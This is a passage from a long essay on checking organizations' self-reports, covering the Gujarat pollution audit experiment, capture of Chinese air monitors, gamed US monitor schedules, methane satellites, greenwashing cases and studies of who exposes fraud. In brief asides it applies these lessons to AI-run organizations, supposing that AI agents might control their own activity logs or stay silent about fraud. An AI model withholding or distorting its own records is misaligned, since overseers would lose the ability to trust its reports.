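Readings can bunch just under the limit without fraud. A plant might clean its smoke just enough to pass, or a friendly regulator might have set a limit that most plants could just meet. In either case the true readings would also fall just under the limit, but the backchecks showed that they didn't.

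The backchecks also found more very low pollution readings than the audits did. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper for an auditor to report a reading just under the limit by default than to sample the smoke properly and document a low figure. Some clean plants therefore probably got worse reports than they deserved.

Plants knew the dates of audit visits in advance. A manager could run the filters or turn down the boiler for the day, and an honest auditor would then record less pollution than a backchecker who arrived unannounced. This may explain some of the gap, but it doesn't explain the bunching well, because there is no particular reason a temporary cut in pollution would put a plant just under the limit. It also doesn't explain how auditors could work for less than the cost of the samples.

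Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants reported 84.5 percent of readings as within the limit, compared with 55.7 percent in the backchecks. Duflo and colleagues treat the difference, about 29 percent of readings, as false reports of compliance. This is a share of readings, not of plants, since each plant had several readings.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, from 29 percent of readings to roughly 5 percent. But they did not stop auditors from altering figures. The table shows that even assigned auditors reported far more readings just under the limit than the backchecks found in that range.

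### The same auditors under two sets of rules

The new rules probably did more than attract better auditors, because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once in 2010. Each of these firms audited some plants that the researchers had assigned to it and others that had hired it directly.

The researchers compared each of these firms' readings under the new rules with its readings for plants that had hired it. A reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new rules. The firms evidently could measure pollution and report it truthfully, but often didn't when the plant was the customer. Higher income can't explain the difference either, since a firm could have spent the extra money on better work for all its clients.

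The comparison is less certain for the size of the error. Auditors hired by the plants understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations on average, and the new rules removed about 70 percent of that understatement. But when the researchers compared each firm only with itself, the estimated improvement was 0.15 standard deviations, and they could not rule out zero improvement at the usual level of confidence.

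The new rules worked by changing the auditors' incentives, so they didn't depend on anyone inside a plant informing on it. That matters for an organization with few human employees who could inform on it, as long as someone outside can take the measurement.

### What the plants did

The reports became more accurate, but this helps the public only if plants then pollute less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed both groups of plants and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules.

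Biochemical oxygen demand measures how much oxygen the organic waste in wastewater will use up as it decays. The legal limit was 30 milligrams per liter. Where the wastewater received no further treatment elsewhere, the backchecks averaged 191, with a standard deviation of 203. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per liter, which is more than the legal limit. Nearly all the clear improvement was in water pollution, which fell by an average of 0.30 standard deviations. The fall in air pollution was smaller and could have been due to chance.

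However, the share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The dirtiest plants had made most of the pollution cuts, and many of them probably remained over the limit. This pattern fits the penalties. The board kept its harshest measures for plants far above the limits, so a plant slightly over the limit risked much less from an honest report.

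The board's willingness to punish was probably essential. In the year before the study, it had cited about a quarter of the plants and cut off utilities at about one in ten. If the board had never acted on accurate reports, plants would have had little reason to spend money on pollution control.

The average effect depends heavily on a few extremely dirty plants among those that hired their own auditors. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the fall in pollution shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had records of violations and also did badly on other pollutants.

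### Which part of the reform mattered

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts only as a package, because they had too few plants to try each part separately. They expected the parts to depend on one another. A flat fee does little good if a plant can pay the auditor extra on the side, and backchecks make those payments riskier. Backchecks are a weak deterrent if plants still choose their auditors, because lenient auditors win more business. Randomly assigned auditors won't report honest readings if the fee is too low to pay for the samples.

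When auditors began to be paid for accuracy in the second year, the pollution they reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The plants are unlikely to have become so much dirtier at that moment, so the auditors had probably become more accurate. Reported pollution had fallen from season to season during the first year of the new rules, and some of that decline may have come from auditors becoming lenient again rather than from plants getting cleaner.

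The evidence for the backchecks is weaker. Late in the experiment, auditors who had recently been backchecked reported more accurately at plants that had hired them directly. They may have realized that the colleges could backcheck those plants too.

The new rules raised the audit fee modestly, by about 21,000 rupees ($420) over what plants usually paid, though the backchecks and administration cost extra. It is hard to say how widely the results apply, because the plants were small or medium-sized, most made textiles, and all were in two regions of one state. In a typical year, roughly three in ten eligible plants in each group filed no audit report, but statistical corrections for the missing reports left the main findings about the auditors largely unchanged.

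Some evidence from finance is consistent with this. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

The experiment lasted only two years, so it doesn't show how companies would behave once they had time to adapt. An auditor who has no ties to a plant when assigned may develop them over time.

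### How Chinese cities won over assigned monitors

*Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) examines a longer test, a reform in which China's central government took air monitoring stations away from the officials whose performance the stations measured.

City governments ran the stations until 2016. The central government judged city leaders partly on air quality, and some cities manipulated the readings because that was easier than cleaning the air. Spraying water near the sensors was common. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, and sometimes took it out when the readings became suspiciously low.

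The central government chose six private firms by tender and handed them the stations. It divided the country's cities into 12 groups and gave each firm two groups, with cities scattered over several provinces, to make it harder for firms to form close ties with local officials. The environment ministry paid the operating costs. Cities could neither choose their monitor nor cut its fee, so the reform had the same basic protections that random assignment and central pay provided in Gujarat.

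The six firms were also major suppliers of environmental monitoring equipment, and a city could still give a procurement contract to the firm that ran its stations. The probability that a city had awarded such a contract was 12.5 percent before the reform and rose by 16.6 percentage points afterwards.

The leaders' ages suggest that the prospect of promotion was a motive. The increase came from cities whose leaders would be 57 or younger at the next National People's Congress, when the government makes most promotion decisions. Fisman and colleagues found no effect in cities whose leaders would be 58 or older, and so too close to compulsory retirement to be promoted. If cities had needed more equipment, the leader's age should not have mattered.

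After a city signed a contract with its monitor, its stations' pollution readings fell, but satellite measurements showed no change. The satellites are much less precise than the stations, but cities can't lower satellite readings by spraying water. By a rough calculation, collusion undid between 65 and 130 percent of the reform's improvement in cities that signed these contracts. A figure above 100 percent would mean that the cities ended up worse off than without the reform.

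Enforcement also weakened. Officials took fewer actions over air pollution against companies within 15 kilometers of a station, compared with companies 30 to 45 kilometers away. Actions over noise and water pollution did not change in this way, so officials had not become laxer about the environment in general.

The cities chose when to sign contracts, so this was not a randomized experiment like Gujarat's. A monitoring firm might, for instance, have lowered its readings before it had a contract in the hope of winning one. Fisman and colleagues argue that this would make the measured effect of a contract smaller than the true effect. The age pattern and the satellite data make an innocent explanation difficult, but neither shows what anyone said or agreed to.

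The obvious fix is to ban monitoring firms from selling anything else to the cities they monitor. Fisman and colleagues know of no public discussion of why the government didn't do this, and speculate that a ban might have discouraged firms from bidding. Financial regulators have faced a similar problem, and US law now restricts which other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit.

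A plant owner in Gujarat could have tried something similar, for example by offering an assigned auditor consulting work. But a college might still have contradicted the auditor's reading about ten days later, and in the second year the auditor would also have risked a pay cut. Over a longer period, plants might have found ways to influence the colleges too.

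## Air monitors, methane satellites and measurement from outside

Chinese cities could influence the firms that ran their air monitors by doing business with them, but they had no influence over the satellites that showed no improvement in the air. Satellites can provide independent measurement, which means observing an organization's conduct or its effects with instruments the organization does not run. The road tests of Volkswagen's cars and the unannounced backchecks in Gujarat did this on the ground. Researchers have since used satellites to check American air monitors and oil and gas companies' methane reports. The methane work has raised the question of how accurate the satellites are.

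### Cleaner air one day in six

Under the US Clean Air Act, EPA sets limits on outdoor pollution, and state and local agencies run the monitors that show whether each county meets the limits. A county that fails faces stricter controls on its factories and can lose federal approval for highway projects. The agencies' readings are self-reports because the governments that produce them also bear the penalties.

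Many monitors collect fine particles on a filter that a technician must fetch and a laboratory must analyze. To save money, EPA let many sites run only one day in six. The sampling day rotates through the week, which should give a fair average, but EPA published the dates a year ahead.

In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) compared pollution on monitored and unmonitored days using a NASA satellite that passes over every morning. The satellite estimates particle pollution from how much sunlight the particles block. Between 2001 and 2013, the air near 1,193 monitoring sites was 1.6 percent dirtier on days when the monitors were off. Pollution stayed flat over the five unmonitored days and dropped on the sixth, when the monitors were on.

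The gap is small, about the size of the usual difference between weekdays and weekends, but it is hard to explain innocently because nothing in nature runs on a six-day cycle. Zou found no gap where nobody had a reason to create one, either at sites that measured every day or at more than 800 sites that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When an agency retired a monitor, the gap in that area closed, although the six-day calendar continued. Pollution rose on the formerly monitored days and barely changed on the others, so people had apparently been cutting pollution on monitored days rather than shifting it to other days.

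The gap also grew with the risk of a penalty. It exceeded 7 percent when a county's fine-particle level in the previous month was above the annual standard, and it disappeared when the level was far below it.

It is less clear who was responsible. A single factory has little reason to cut its emissions for a monitor that measures a whole area's air, but local governments have a strong reason to want lower readings, and they forecast air quality daily. Zou found that they were 10 percent more likely to issue a public warning, which asks residents to drive less and save energy, on a monitored day. That is only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so warnings can't explain the whole gap. Counties with many wood-product makers, which often run below capacity and could adjust their output, also tended to have large gaps, but none of this evidence shows that an official asked a factory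 to slow down.

A monitor's location is predictable too. *Disguised Pollution*, a working paper on US power plants, reports slightly higher emissions when the wind carries them away from monitors. A one-standard-deviation shift in wind direction raised sulfur dioxide emissions by 0.8 percent, and cleaner plants showed no such response.

### Monitors that stop on bad days

Running a monitor every day eliminates scheduled days without monitoring, but the agency that runs it can still switch it off. EPA typically lets each monitor miss up to 25% of its required readings in a calendar quarter and leaves the missing days out of the average.

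*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) opens with an air monitor on the roof of a Jersey City firehouse. In September 2013, officials closed lanes to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing days of traffic jams. The monitor recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, its longest outage in a decade. EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. The outage had begun three days before the lanes closed, and Mu and colleagues don't claim to explain it.

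They asked instead whether the monitor tended to stop when officials expected bad air. Jersey City issued 21 pollution alerts from 2007 to 2014. The monitor normally captured 88 percent of its data, but on alert days the rate fell by 28 percentage points, or about a third.

Mu and colleagues ran the same test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. With so many tests, some monitors will look suspicious by luck, so the researchers assigned each monitor fake alert dates at random and checked how often these produced a drop as large as the real one. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. The test didn't take location into account, so the clustering suggests that something about the local or state agencies was involved. A monitor was also 64 percent more likely to look suspicious if its county was already violating a standard.

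EPA officials offered Mu and colleagues a more innocent explanation, that agencies take monitors down for maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. The researchers reply that the monitors then missed the peaks the maintenance was supposedly for. The pattern doesn't show what anyone intended, but a regulator could use it to decide which agencies to question.

### The inspector general's report

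The EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, examined both problems in its September 2025 report, *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring*. Like Zou, the report compared pollution on days when monitors were on with pollution on days when they were off, but it got different results. The table shows how much dirtier the air was on days without monitoring.

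| Schedule | Zou, 2001–2013 | EPA Office of Inspector General, 2014–2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every day | No gap | About 4% |
| One day in three | Under 0.3%, possibly zero | About 9% |
| One day in six | 1.6% | Inconclusive |

The top row compares different things. Zou used the daily monitors as a control and tested whether air quality around them followed the six-day calendar. The inspector general examined days when a daily monitor was offline, a check that could reveal strategic shutdowns.

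The results for one day in three are harder to reconcile, but there are reasons to trust Zou's more. Zou's figures held up after adjustments for season, weather and location. The inspector general's national estimate was not adjusted for these factors and included wildfire smoke. It also relied on pollution maps that blended satellite data with readings from ground monitors, which made the comparison less independent.

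The inspector general's site-by-site results are more persuasive for intermittent monitors. Of 423 sites with these monitors, 151 (35.7 percent) had clearly dirtier air when the monitors were off, and only 17 when they were on. Sites with daily monitors showed no such imbalance, as 22 were dirtier when the monitors were off and 24 when they were on. If the dirtier days had counted, 31 of the suspicious sites would have failed the 2024 fine-particle standard instead of meeting it. The report found no evidence of malicious behavior at any specific site.

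EPA said its own analyses did not support the findings, but did not share those analyses with the inspector general. An earlier EPA check had found that 79 of 1,343 fine-particle monitors missed more readings on high-pollution days, although the network as a whole did not. EPA would have trouble catching such gaps in its audits. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's air agency, staff examined about 20 data points, while the agency would have submitted around 446,000 for fine particles alone over the three years covered.

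EPA stopped posting the monitoring calendar in December 2024 and promised that by January 30, 2026 it would have a tool to screen for suspicious monitors. Withholding the calendar is a weak remedy, because anyone with an old copy can work out future sampling days by counting forward three or six days at a time, and state and local agencies still receive the new one. The move to daily monitoring probably matters more. Sites that monitor only intermittently fell from 58 percent of the fine-particle network in 2014 to 20 percent in 2023.

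A polluter who sees a monitor's readings live can game even continuous monitoring. In 2017, Texas gave one company readings at five-minute intervals, and a news organization alleged that the company used them to adjust its emissions and keep pollution low at a nearby monitor. Oklahoma gave the same company similar access but withdrew it after an allegation of this kind.

### Filling gaps with high readings

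A regulator can also penalize missing data. EPA does this in its Acid Rain Program, which limits sulfur dioxide from power plants and lets them trade emission permits. Zou told Resources, a publication of the research institute Resources for the Future, that if a plant's data fall below a required level of completeness, EPA fills the gaps with the highest recent reading. The program gets very complete data as a result.

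Suppose a county's air monitor must take ten readings, and their average can't exceed 9. Nine of the readings are 8, and the agency forecasts 28 for the tenth day. If the agency takes that reading and the forecast is right, the average is 10 and the county fails. If it skips the day and the regulator ignores the gap, the average is 8 and the county passes. But if the regulator fills the gap with the highest recent reading, say 30, the average is 10.2, so skipping the day gives the county a slightly worse result than measuring.

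An agency benefits from skipping a reading only if the true value would have been higher than the substitute. It could still be tempted to skip on a record-breaking day, unless the regulator adds a margin to the substitute or looks back far enough to find a worse day. The rule also penalizes an agency whose monitor really did break, though that gives the agency a reason to keep a spare.

The rule's advantage is that nobody has to prove why a reading is missing. This could be useful wherever the party being checked also controls the recorder, as may happen with AI agents' activity logs. For ordinary air monitors, federal rules allow EPA to substitute the highest readings for missing ones at some sites that fall below the 75 percent requirement, but an agency can skip many high-pollution days and still meet that requirement.

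Mu and colleagues also tried a more conservative method, filling gaps with readings from monitors within 20 miles and giving the nearest ones the most weight. It reproduced known readings well but could fill only 38.6 percent of the gaps, because the rest were at monitors with no others within 20 miles.

### How a plume becomes an emission rate

Methane is the main ingredient of natural gas, and over 20 years it warms the climate more than 80 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Oil and gas sites leak it from wells, tanks and pipes, vent it on purpose, and burn some of it off in flares. Some satellites look for plumes from individual sites by measuring sunlight reflected from the ground. Methane absorbs particular infrared wavelengths, so where these are unusually weak there is extra gas in the air. The rest of a typical calculation goes as follows:

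1. Software converts the missing light in each pixel into a mass of methane above the normal background.
2. An analyst or a program outlines the plume and adds up the extra methane inside it, *M*.
3. A weather model supplies the wind speed, which the team may convert into an effective speed for the plume, *U*.
4. The emission rate is *Q* = *MU*/*L*, where *L* is a measure of the plume's length.

For example, a plume might contain 500 kg of extra methane and stretch 1,000 meters in a wind of 5 meters per second. The French company Kayrros multiplies the wind speed by 0.34 and adds 0.44 to get an effective speed of about 2.1 meters per second. At that speed the gas crosses the plume in roughly 470 seconds, so the source must be emitting a little over 1 kg per second, or about 3.9 metric tons an hour.

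The satellite doesn't measure the wind, and an error in the wind speed carries over almost directly into the emissions estimate. Teams also treat the wind differently. The supplement to *Unlocking credible space-based methane sensing through a year-long single-blind test* describes the methods of 15 teams. The nonprofit Carbon Mapper makes no conversion to an effective wind speed. A United Nations team changed its conversion for one instrument partway through the trial, which lowered its earlier estimates.

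MethaneSAT worked on a larger scale. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American advocacy group, and its partners launched the satellite in March 2024, at a cost of $88 million according to Inside Climate News' *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution*. It mapped regions more than 200 km across in cells of about 4 km, so its estimates could include small leaks too scattered to form a visible plume. Its scientists estimated how much each cell emitted from the methane in the air and the winds.

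Those totals include methane from cattle, landfills and coal mines. Williams, Benmergui and colleagues, in *Methane intensity and emissions across major oil and gas basins*, divided them among sources mainly in the proportions given by existing inventories. If the inventories attributed 80 percent of a cell's methane to oil and gas, and MethaneSAT measured 10 tons an hour, the oil and gas estimate was 8 tons an hour. That estimate therefore depends partly on the same kind of inventory that the satellite was supposed to check.

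### Why a gap need not be a lie

MethaneSAT's February 2026 assessment covers 45 oil and gas regions that account for half of the world's onshore production. Overall, emissions there were 50 percent higher than in two official inventories, the EPA's and a widely used global database.

The average combines overestimates and underestimates. Emissions were three times the inventory figure where gas made up at least a fifth of the energy produced, but 30 percent below it in regions that produced almost entirely oil. If companies were simply hiding methane, it would be odd for the official figures to be too high in some regions.

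The errors may come mainly from how people compile inventories. They usually count the equipment and multiply by an emission factor, a standard figure for what one such item emits, instead of measuring each site. If the factor for a storage tank is 2 kg an hour and a region has 1,000 tanks, the inventory will show 2 tons an hour. But if 20 of the tanks have stuck hatches and each leaks 100 kg an hour, the true total is nearly 4 tons an hour. The inventory then shows only about half of the emissions, even though everyone followed the official method.

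Timing can add to the gap. For the American regions, Williams and colleagues compared measurements from 2024 and 2025 with an EPA map of 2020 emissions.

Still, following the official method doesn't prove good faith. A company that reports by formula has little reason to look for stuck hatches, since finding them would only create work. If it has already found them with its own aircraft and still files the formula's figure, it is much closer to deceiving people. The satellite total would be the same in either case, so it can't show whether the company knew about the hatches.

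A regional total also can't show which company is responsible. In eight major US basins, MethaneSAT traced 40 percent of the methane from production-only areas to places that supplied less than 7 percent of the output. Many of those places have old wells that produce very little. A large operator could report accurately while others around it don't.

### Satellite data against company reports

In *Emissions dissonance*, a study from King's College London, Lepere, Maso and colleagues (2025) tried to check the emissions of named companies rather than regions. They compared 279 companies' reported greenhouse gas emissions for 2022 with figures from Climate TRACE, a nonprofit project that combines satellite data with other sources. They counted a difference of more than 20 percent in either direction as a discrepancy.

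| Company's report compared with Climate TRACE | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| At least 20% lower | 75 |
| Within 20% | 29 |
| At least 20% higher | 175 |

Among the 75 apparent under-reporters, the median company's Climate TRACE figure was about three and a half times the figure it reported. Thirty-three of them were US energy companies. Thirty-five of the 75 said their sustainability reports had been audited. The lack of an audit did not predict under-reporting in an analysis that controlled for size, industry and country.

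Lepere and colleagues call the Climate TRACE figures "observed," which is too strong. The oil and gas figures come partly from engineering models, and Climate TRACE publishes no numerical margins of error for them. Lepere and colleagues attribute the 175 higher reports to facilities missing from the database. That is plausible, but a database with gaps that large is a weak standard for judging the other 75 reports.

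Ownership is another possible source of error. The researchers divided each site's emissions among its owners by their shares. But under a common accounting method, the company that operates a site reports all of the site's emissions and the other owners report none. A company that owns 40 percent of a field run by another company could therefore appear to under-report without having done anything wrong.

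The researchers ruled out one simple explanation by checking the 75 companies' published reports by hand. They found small discrepancies in only three, none large enough to change the result. The study is a reasonable way to choose which companies to investigate, but it doesn't show that the 75 filed false reports.

### Testing the satellites

The best check on a methane satellite is a single-blind test, in which researchers release methane at a metered rate and the satellite teams estimate that rate without knowing whether there was a release or how large it was. *Single-blind test of nine methane-sensing satellite systems from three continents* covered 82 releases, and 55 percent of the estimates fell within 50 percent of the metered rate. Estimates this accurate are good enough to find a huge leak and send someone to fix it, but they are weak evidence that a company has under-reported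 its emissions by a fifth.

The year-long trial in 2025 included 12 releases for MethaneSAT, but its team submitted no results. The researchers who ran the trial say the reasons "were not made clear". The window for reporting the first quarter's results closed before the satellite failed in June 2025, so the failure alone doesn't explain the omission.

MethaneSAT's owner was asking others to accept measurement in place of self-reports, so its own figures should meet the same standard. The missing results are not evidence that the instrument was inaccurate. But even a good score would have only partly supported MethaneSAT's main claim, which is about the total emissions from thousands of leaks across a whole region, because the trial tested plumes from a single known source.

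Detection limits affect satellites that look for individual plumes more than they affect MethaneSAT. The International Energy Agency's *Recent insights from methane emissions studies* reports that the Tanager-1 satellite has a 90 percent chance of detecting a leak above roughly 100 kg an hour. Data from fixed sensors at 940 American oil and gas sites suggest that 80 to 90 percent of the methane there is emitted at lower rates. But a study of the New Mexico part of the Permian Basin attributed about half of the methane to very large leaks, so the share that such satellites miss is uncertain.

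Leaks are also intermittent. In one study, satellites detected emissions from oil and gas sites in about 15 percent of observations, so a single image showing no methane is weak evidence that a site doesn't leak. But a plant manager would find it hard to time leaks to avoid the satellites, because many leaks are accidents.

### The Senate inquiry and a test of one company

The Permian Basin, in Texas and New Mexico, is the most productive oil field in the United States. Its methane emissions are about four times EPA's figure, based on MethaneSAT's data. In March 2026, Sheldon Whitehouse, the senior Democrat on the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, wrote to the basin's eight largest producers, according to the committee's *Recent satellite data show methane emissions four times higher than industry reports*. He asked for their own emissions estimates, how they measured their methane,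 and whether they use data from flights and satellites in the emissions they report, with answers due by April 1. The answers to the last question would help to show whether low figures come from a bad formula or from selective reporting.

Early replies to the press didn't settle the matter. Chevron said it looked forward to working with the senator, and EOG Resources pointed to a sustainability report putting its methane emissions rate at 0.04 percent, according to Inside Climate News' *Senator Launches Investigation Into Methane Pollution in the Permian Basin*. The research firm S&P Global Energy said the discrepancy came from how EPA requires companies to report.

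MethaneSAT measured losses across the whole basin equal to 2.4 percent of the gas sold, but that doesn't refute EOG's figure. If one company produced a tenth of the gas and lost 0.04 percent of it, the others would need to lose only about 2.7 percent to bring the average to 2.4. The basin-wide rate is harder to reconcile with the industry's promises, since ExxonMobil and Occidental have pledged to cut their own rates to 0.2 percent by 2030.

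Companies face little federal pressure to resolve the discrepancy. A charge on excess methane took effect in January 2025, but Congress and President Trump overturned the rule implementing it two months later. Lepere and colleagues propose that regulators assign each oil and gas company a default figure from satellite and remote-sensing data, which the company could change only by using approved methods. As with the Acid Rain Program's rule for missing data, a company that disliked its figure would have to produce better evidence. Errors in the satellite data would cost honest companies money, so regulators would need much better blind-test results first.

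A more careful approach is to measure one company's site from the air. *Assessing OGMP 2.0-reported asset-level methane emissions using independent atmospheric measurements* (Stavropoulou, Lorente and colleagues, 2026) compared what Jonah Energy reported for a gas field in Wyoming with two sets of aircraft measurements. The company commissioned one set, and one of its employees co-wrote the paper, so the comparison was not fully independent. The other set came from an aircraft carrying the same type of instrument as MethaneSAT. The field stands apart from other oil and gas sites, so there was little doubt whose methane the aircraft had measured. In the Permian, where many operators work side by side, a similar flight could pick up several companies' emissions.

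## The insider who reported DWS, and the frauds that stay hidden

A satellite can measure the methane over an oil field, but it can't show whether the operator already knew about the leaks. An employee might know. No instrument could have checked what DWS, a German fund manager, claimed about how its staff chose investments. The firm's former head of sustainability challenged those claims in public, and authorities in two countries later fined DWS.

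### What DWS claimed and what Fixler reported

DWS is an asset manager, and Deutsche Bank owns 80 percent of the company. DWS advertised itself as a "leader" in ESG and said ESG was "an integral part of our DNA". It also sold funds with "ESG integration", which means analysts consider environmental and social factors when they research and recommend investments.

Desiree Fixler, DWS's former sustainability chief, went public in August 2021. She said the firm had painted "a rosier-than-reality picture" of its ESG work for investors, according to The D&O Diary's *Deutsche Bank Asset Management Unit Pays €25M Greenwashing Fine* (2025). She also alleged that its 2020 annual report misled investors about the size of its ESG assets, according to The Irish Times' *Deutsche Bank’s asset manager fined €25mn over greenwashing scandal* (2025).

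An outsider would have had trouble checking the claim about ESG integration. A fund that integrates ESG can still buy shares in an oil company, as long as its analysts have weighed the risks. Another fund could buy the same shares without weighing them, and the two lists of holdings would look identical. The evidence is in research notes and internal meetings, so Fixler was much better placed to see a problem than any investor.

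The SEC investigated DWS's American subsidiary after her allegations. From August 2018 until late 2021, the subsidiary failed to adequately carry out parts of its ESG policy, according to the SEC's *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023). It also lacked proper procedures for making sure its public statements about ESG products were accurate. The ESG penalty was $19 million, and the other $6 million in the title was for separate failures in its anti-money-laundering controls. Like Vale, DWS settled without admitting or denying the findings.

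About 50 officials raided Deutsche Bank's headquarters in Germany in May 2022, Hetzner (2022) reported in Fortune. According to the investment magazine IPE, prosecutors suspected at the time that DWS had considered ESG factors in only a minority of investments, contrary to its funds' sales prospectuses.

In April 2025, the prosecutors reached a milder conclusion. They fined DWS €25 million and said that its claims to be a leader did not match reality. The case covered the same behavior as the SEC's, according to Claims Journal's *Deutsche Bank's DWS Pays $27M in German Greenwashing Case* (2025). DWS (2025) conceded that its marketing had been "sometimes exuberant" and said that the prosecutors had identified a "negligent infringement".

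Neither outcome established that anyone at DWS set out to deceive investors. The SEC's findings were about the firm's procedures and didn't settle whether the asset total in the annual report was wrong. But they do support Fixler's main complaint, that the firm's advertising overstated what it did in practice.

The penalties also came slowly, the American one more than two years after Fixler's disclosure and the German one more than three and a half years after it.

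### The fines and the share price

The fall in DWS's share price was probably a heavier penalty than either authority's fine. Its shares plunged in 2021, according to RTTNews' *German Authorities Penalize DWS 25Mln Euros For Greenwashing Misconduct*. The two fines add up to about €43 million, while a company worth €5 billion loses €50 million in market value if its share price falls by 1 percent.

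A fall in market value is an imprecise punishment, though. It partly reflects investors' guesses about future fines, legal costs and lost clients. Shareholders bear it even if they had no part in the advertising. Managers suffer mainly if they own shares or lose their jobs, as DWS's chief executive did. The firm announced his departure a day after the raid, according to Morningstar's *DWS Is in Deep Doo Doo Over Greenwashing. Here's Why*.

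Like a fine, the loss depends on exposure. If Fixler and everyone else had kept quiet, investors would have had no reason to sell.

### Checking a fund against its holdings

Outsiders can check some investment claims without an insider's help. If a fund says it owns no coal miners, they need only a list of its holdings and a definition of a coal miner. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), a financial regulator, won two large penalties in cases where funds held investments they had said they excluded.

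One concerned Vanguard's "Ethically Conscious" bond fund, which opened in August 2018 and grew to more than A$1 billion. Vanguard said the fund followed an index that excluded companies in industries such as fossil fuels. But O'Bryan (2024) found in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Vanguard Investments Australia Ltd (No 2)* that nobody had researched or screened about 74 percent of the fund by value.

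That figure measures missing checks and says little about how unethical the investments were. The screen covered mainly companies, while the fund also held government bonds and securitized debt. Even among companies, the screen had gaps:

- It generally covered only companies listed on a stock exchange.
- When related companies shared one stock-market ticker, researchers examined only the one with the most debt and applied the result to the rest.
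- From July 2020, the fossil fuel screen missed companies that earned money from transporting or exploring for thermal coal.

The fund held at least 23 securities from 12 issuers that broke its own criteria.

People had raised questions about the screening early on. In August 2018, an association that certifies responsible investments told Vanguard that the screen reached only about 15 or 16 percent of the fund. A Vanguard analyst replied that it reached 48 percent. The figure later agreed was about 26 percent. In October, a senior manager asked Bloomberg, which compiled the index, to correct a fact sheet that overstated the screening. Two months later, the same manager also overstated it in a video interview. In 2019, a potential investor asked why the fund held securities that seemed related to fossil fuels.

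None of this reached the people who could have corrected the fund's documents, according to Vanguard's head of product. The team that understood the index was separate from the one that maintained the disclosures, and there was no rule for when staff had to raise a problem. Delmas and Burbano list this kind of poor communication between departments among the causes of greenwashing. When Vanguard's head of risk learned of the errors in February 2021, the firm halted trading in the fund's listed units the same day and reported itself to ASIC.

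O'Bryan found that Vanguard had been reckless in its press release, interview and presentation, which implied that every security had been screened. He did not find recklessness in the formal disclosure documents, which limited the claim to companies. The penalty was A$12.9 million, after a 25 percent discount for cooperation.

Active Super, a pension fund used mainly by local council workers, made more specific promises. It said it had eliminated certain investments and, after the invasion of Ukraine, that Russia was "out". *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v LGSS Pty Ltd (No 3)* (O'Callaghan, 2025) lists examples of investments the fund held at the time.

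| Stated exclusion | Companies the fund held |
| --- | --- |
| Gambling | SkyCity, PointsBet |
| Coal mining | Whitehaven Coal, Coronado |
| Oil tar sands | ConocoPhillips, Shell |
| Russia | Gazprom, Sberbank |

The fund's lawyer stressed that these were a very small share of its investments. Its Russian shares, for instance, made up 0.1 percent of the portfolio in February 2022. But Active Super had promised to hold none, and some of its material used the words "No Way".

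The fund was able to dispute some definitions. It said that a reasonable person wouldn't count lottery tickets as gambling, and that its promises didn't cover shares it held indirectly through pooled funds. O'Callaghan called many of its arguments "contrived". Better wording, such as stating whether an exclusion covered indirect holdings, would have prevented some of these disputes.

Active Super's staff had most of the relevant information. Its investment committee regularly received papers that listed holdings in restricted companies, including Whitehaven and SkyCity. But at the penalty hearing, O'Callaghan said a fund member would have had to be "pretty diligent" to find the holdings before ASIC investigated. The fund reported itself about three months after that investigation began. In March 2025 the court ordered it to pay A$10.5 million, or $6.7 million according to *Australian Pension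 Fund Fined A$10.5 Million for Greenwashing* (Bainbridge and Said, 2025).

Comparing claims with holdings takes little work and doesn't depend on an insider brave enough to speak up, but it needs reliable data on what each company does. Active Super bought its data from the research firm MSCI, whose 2020 data didn't flag PointsBet, a betting company that had listed on the stock exchange in 2019. The method also works only for claims about what a fund owns. A manager who wants to avoid such checks can stop promising to exclude coal and promise to "consider" climate risk instead. As at DWS, the fund's holdings wouldn't show whether the manager had kept that promise.

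As with Volkswagen, proving a gap between claims and practice was easier than proving what people knew. The holdings showed that the funds' claims were false, but ASIC needed internal emails to argue that Vanguard had been reckless, and it used legal notices to get them.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

DWS is a single, famous case, so it can't show how often insiders are the ones who expose fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) covers all reported frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. Their working paper gives these shares.

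| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| Employees | 19% |
| Industry regulators | 16% |
| Media | 14% |
| Auditors | 14% |
| SEC | 6% |
| Others | 31% |

Employees revealed more cases than any other named group, but still fewer than one in five. The SEC and the auditors, whose job includes looking for this kind of fraud, together revealed 20 percent. People with an explicit duty to find fraud made 35 percent of the discoveries before Congress tightened the rules for company auditors in 2002, and slightly more than half afterwards.

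The variety of sources is partly reassuring, because journalists or industry regulators may still expose a company that silences its employees. But a journalist's story may begin with a tip from an employee, so the groups are less independent than they appear in the table. If an organization has few employees, some of these outsiders could also fail to learn of a fraud there, unless its AI agents were willing to talk.

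Money seems to affect whether employees come forward. An employee who reports a fraud may lose a career, while the benefits go mostly to strangers. In the United States, people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money it recovers. Dyck and colleagues found that such rewards influenced detection without increasing frivolous lawsuits, and suggested extending them to corporate fraud generally. An earlier version of the study (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) found that reputation was usually a weak incentive, except for journalists covering large cases.

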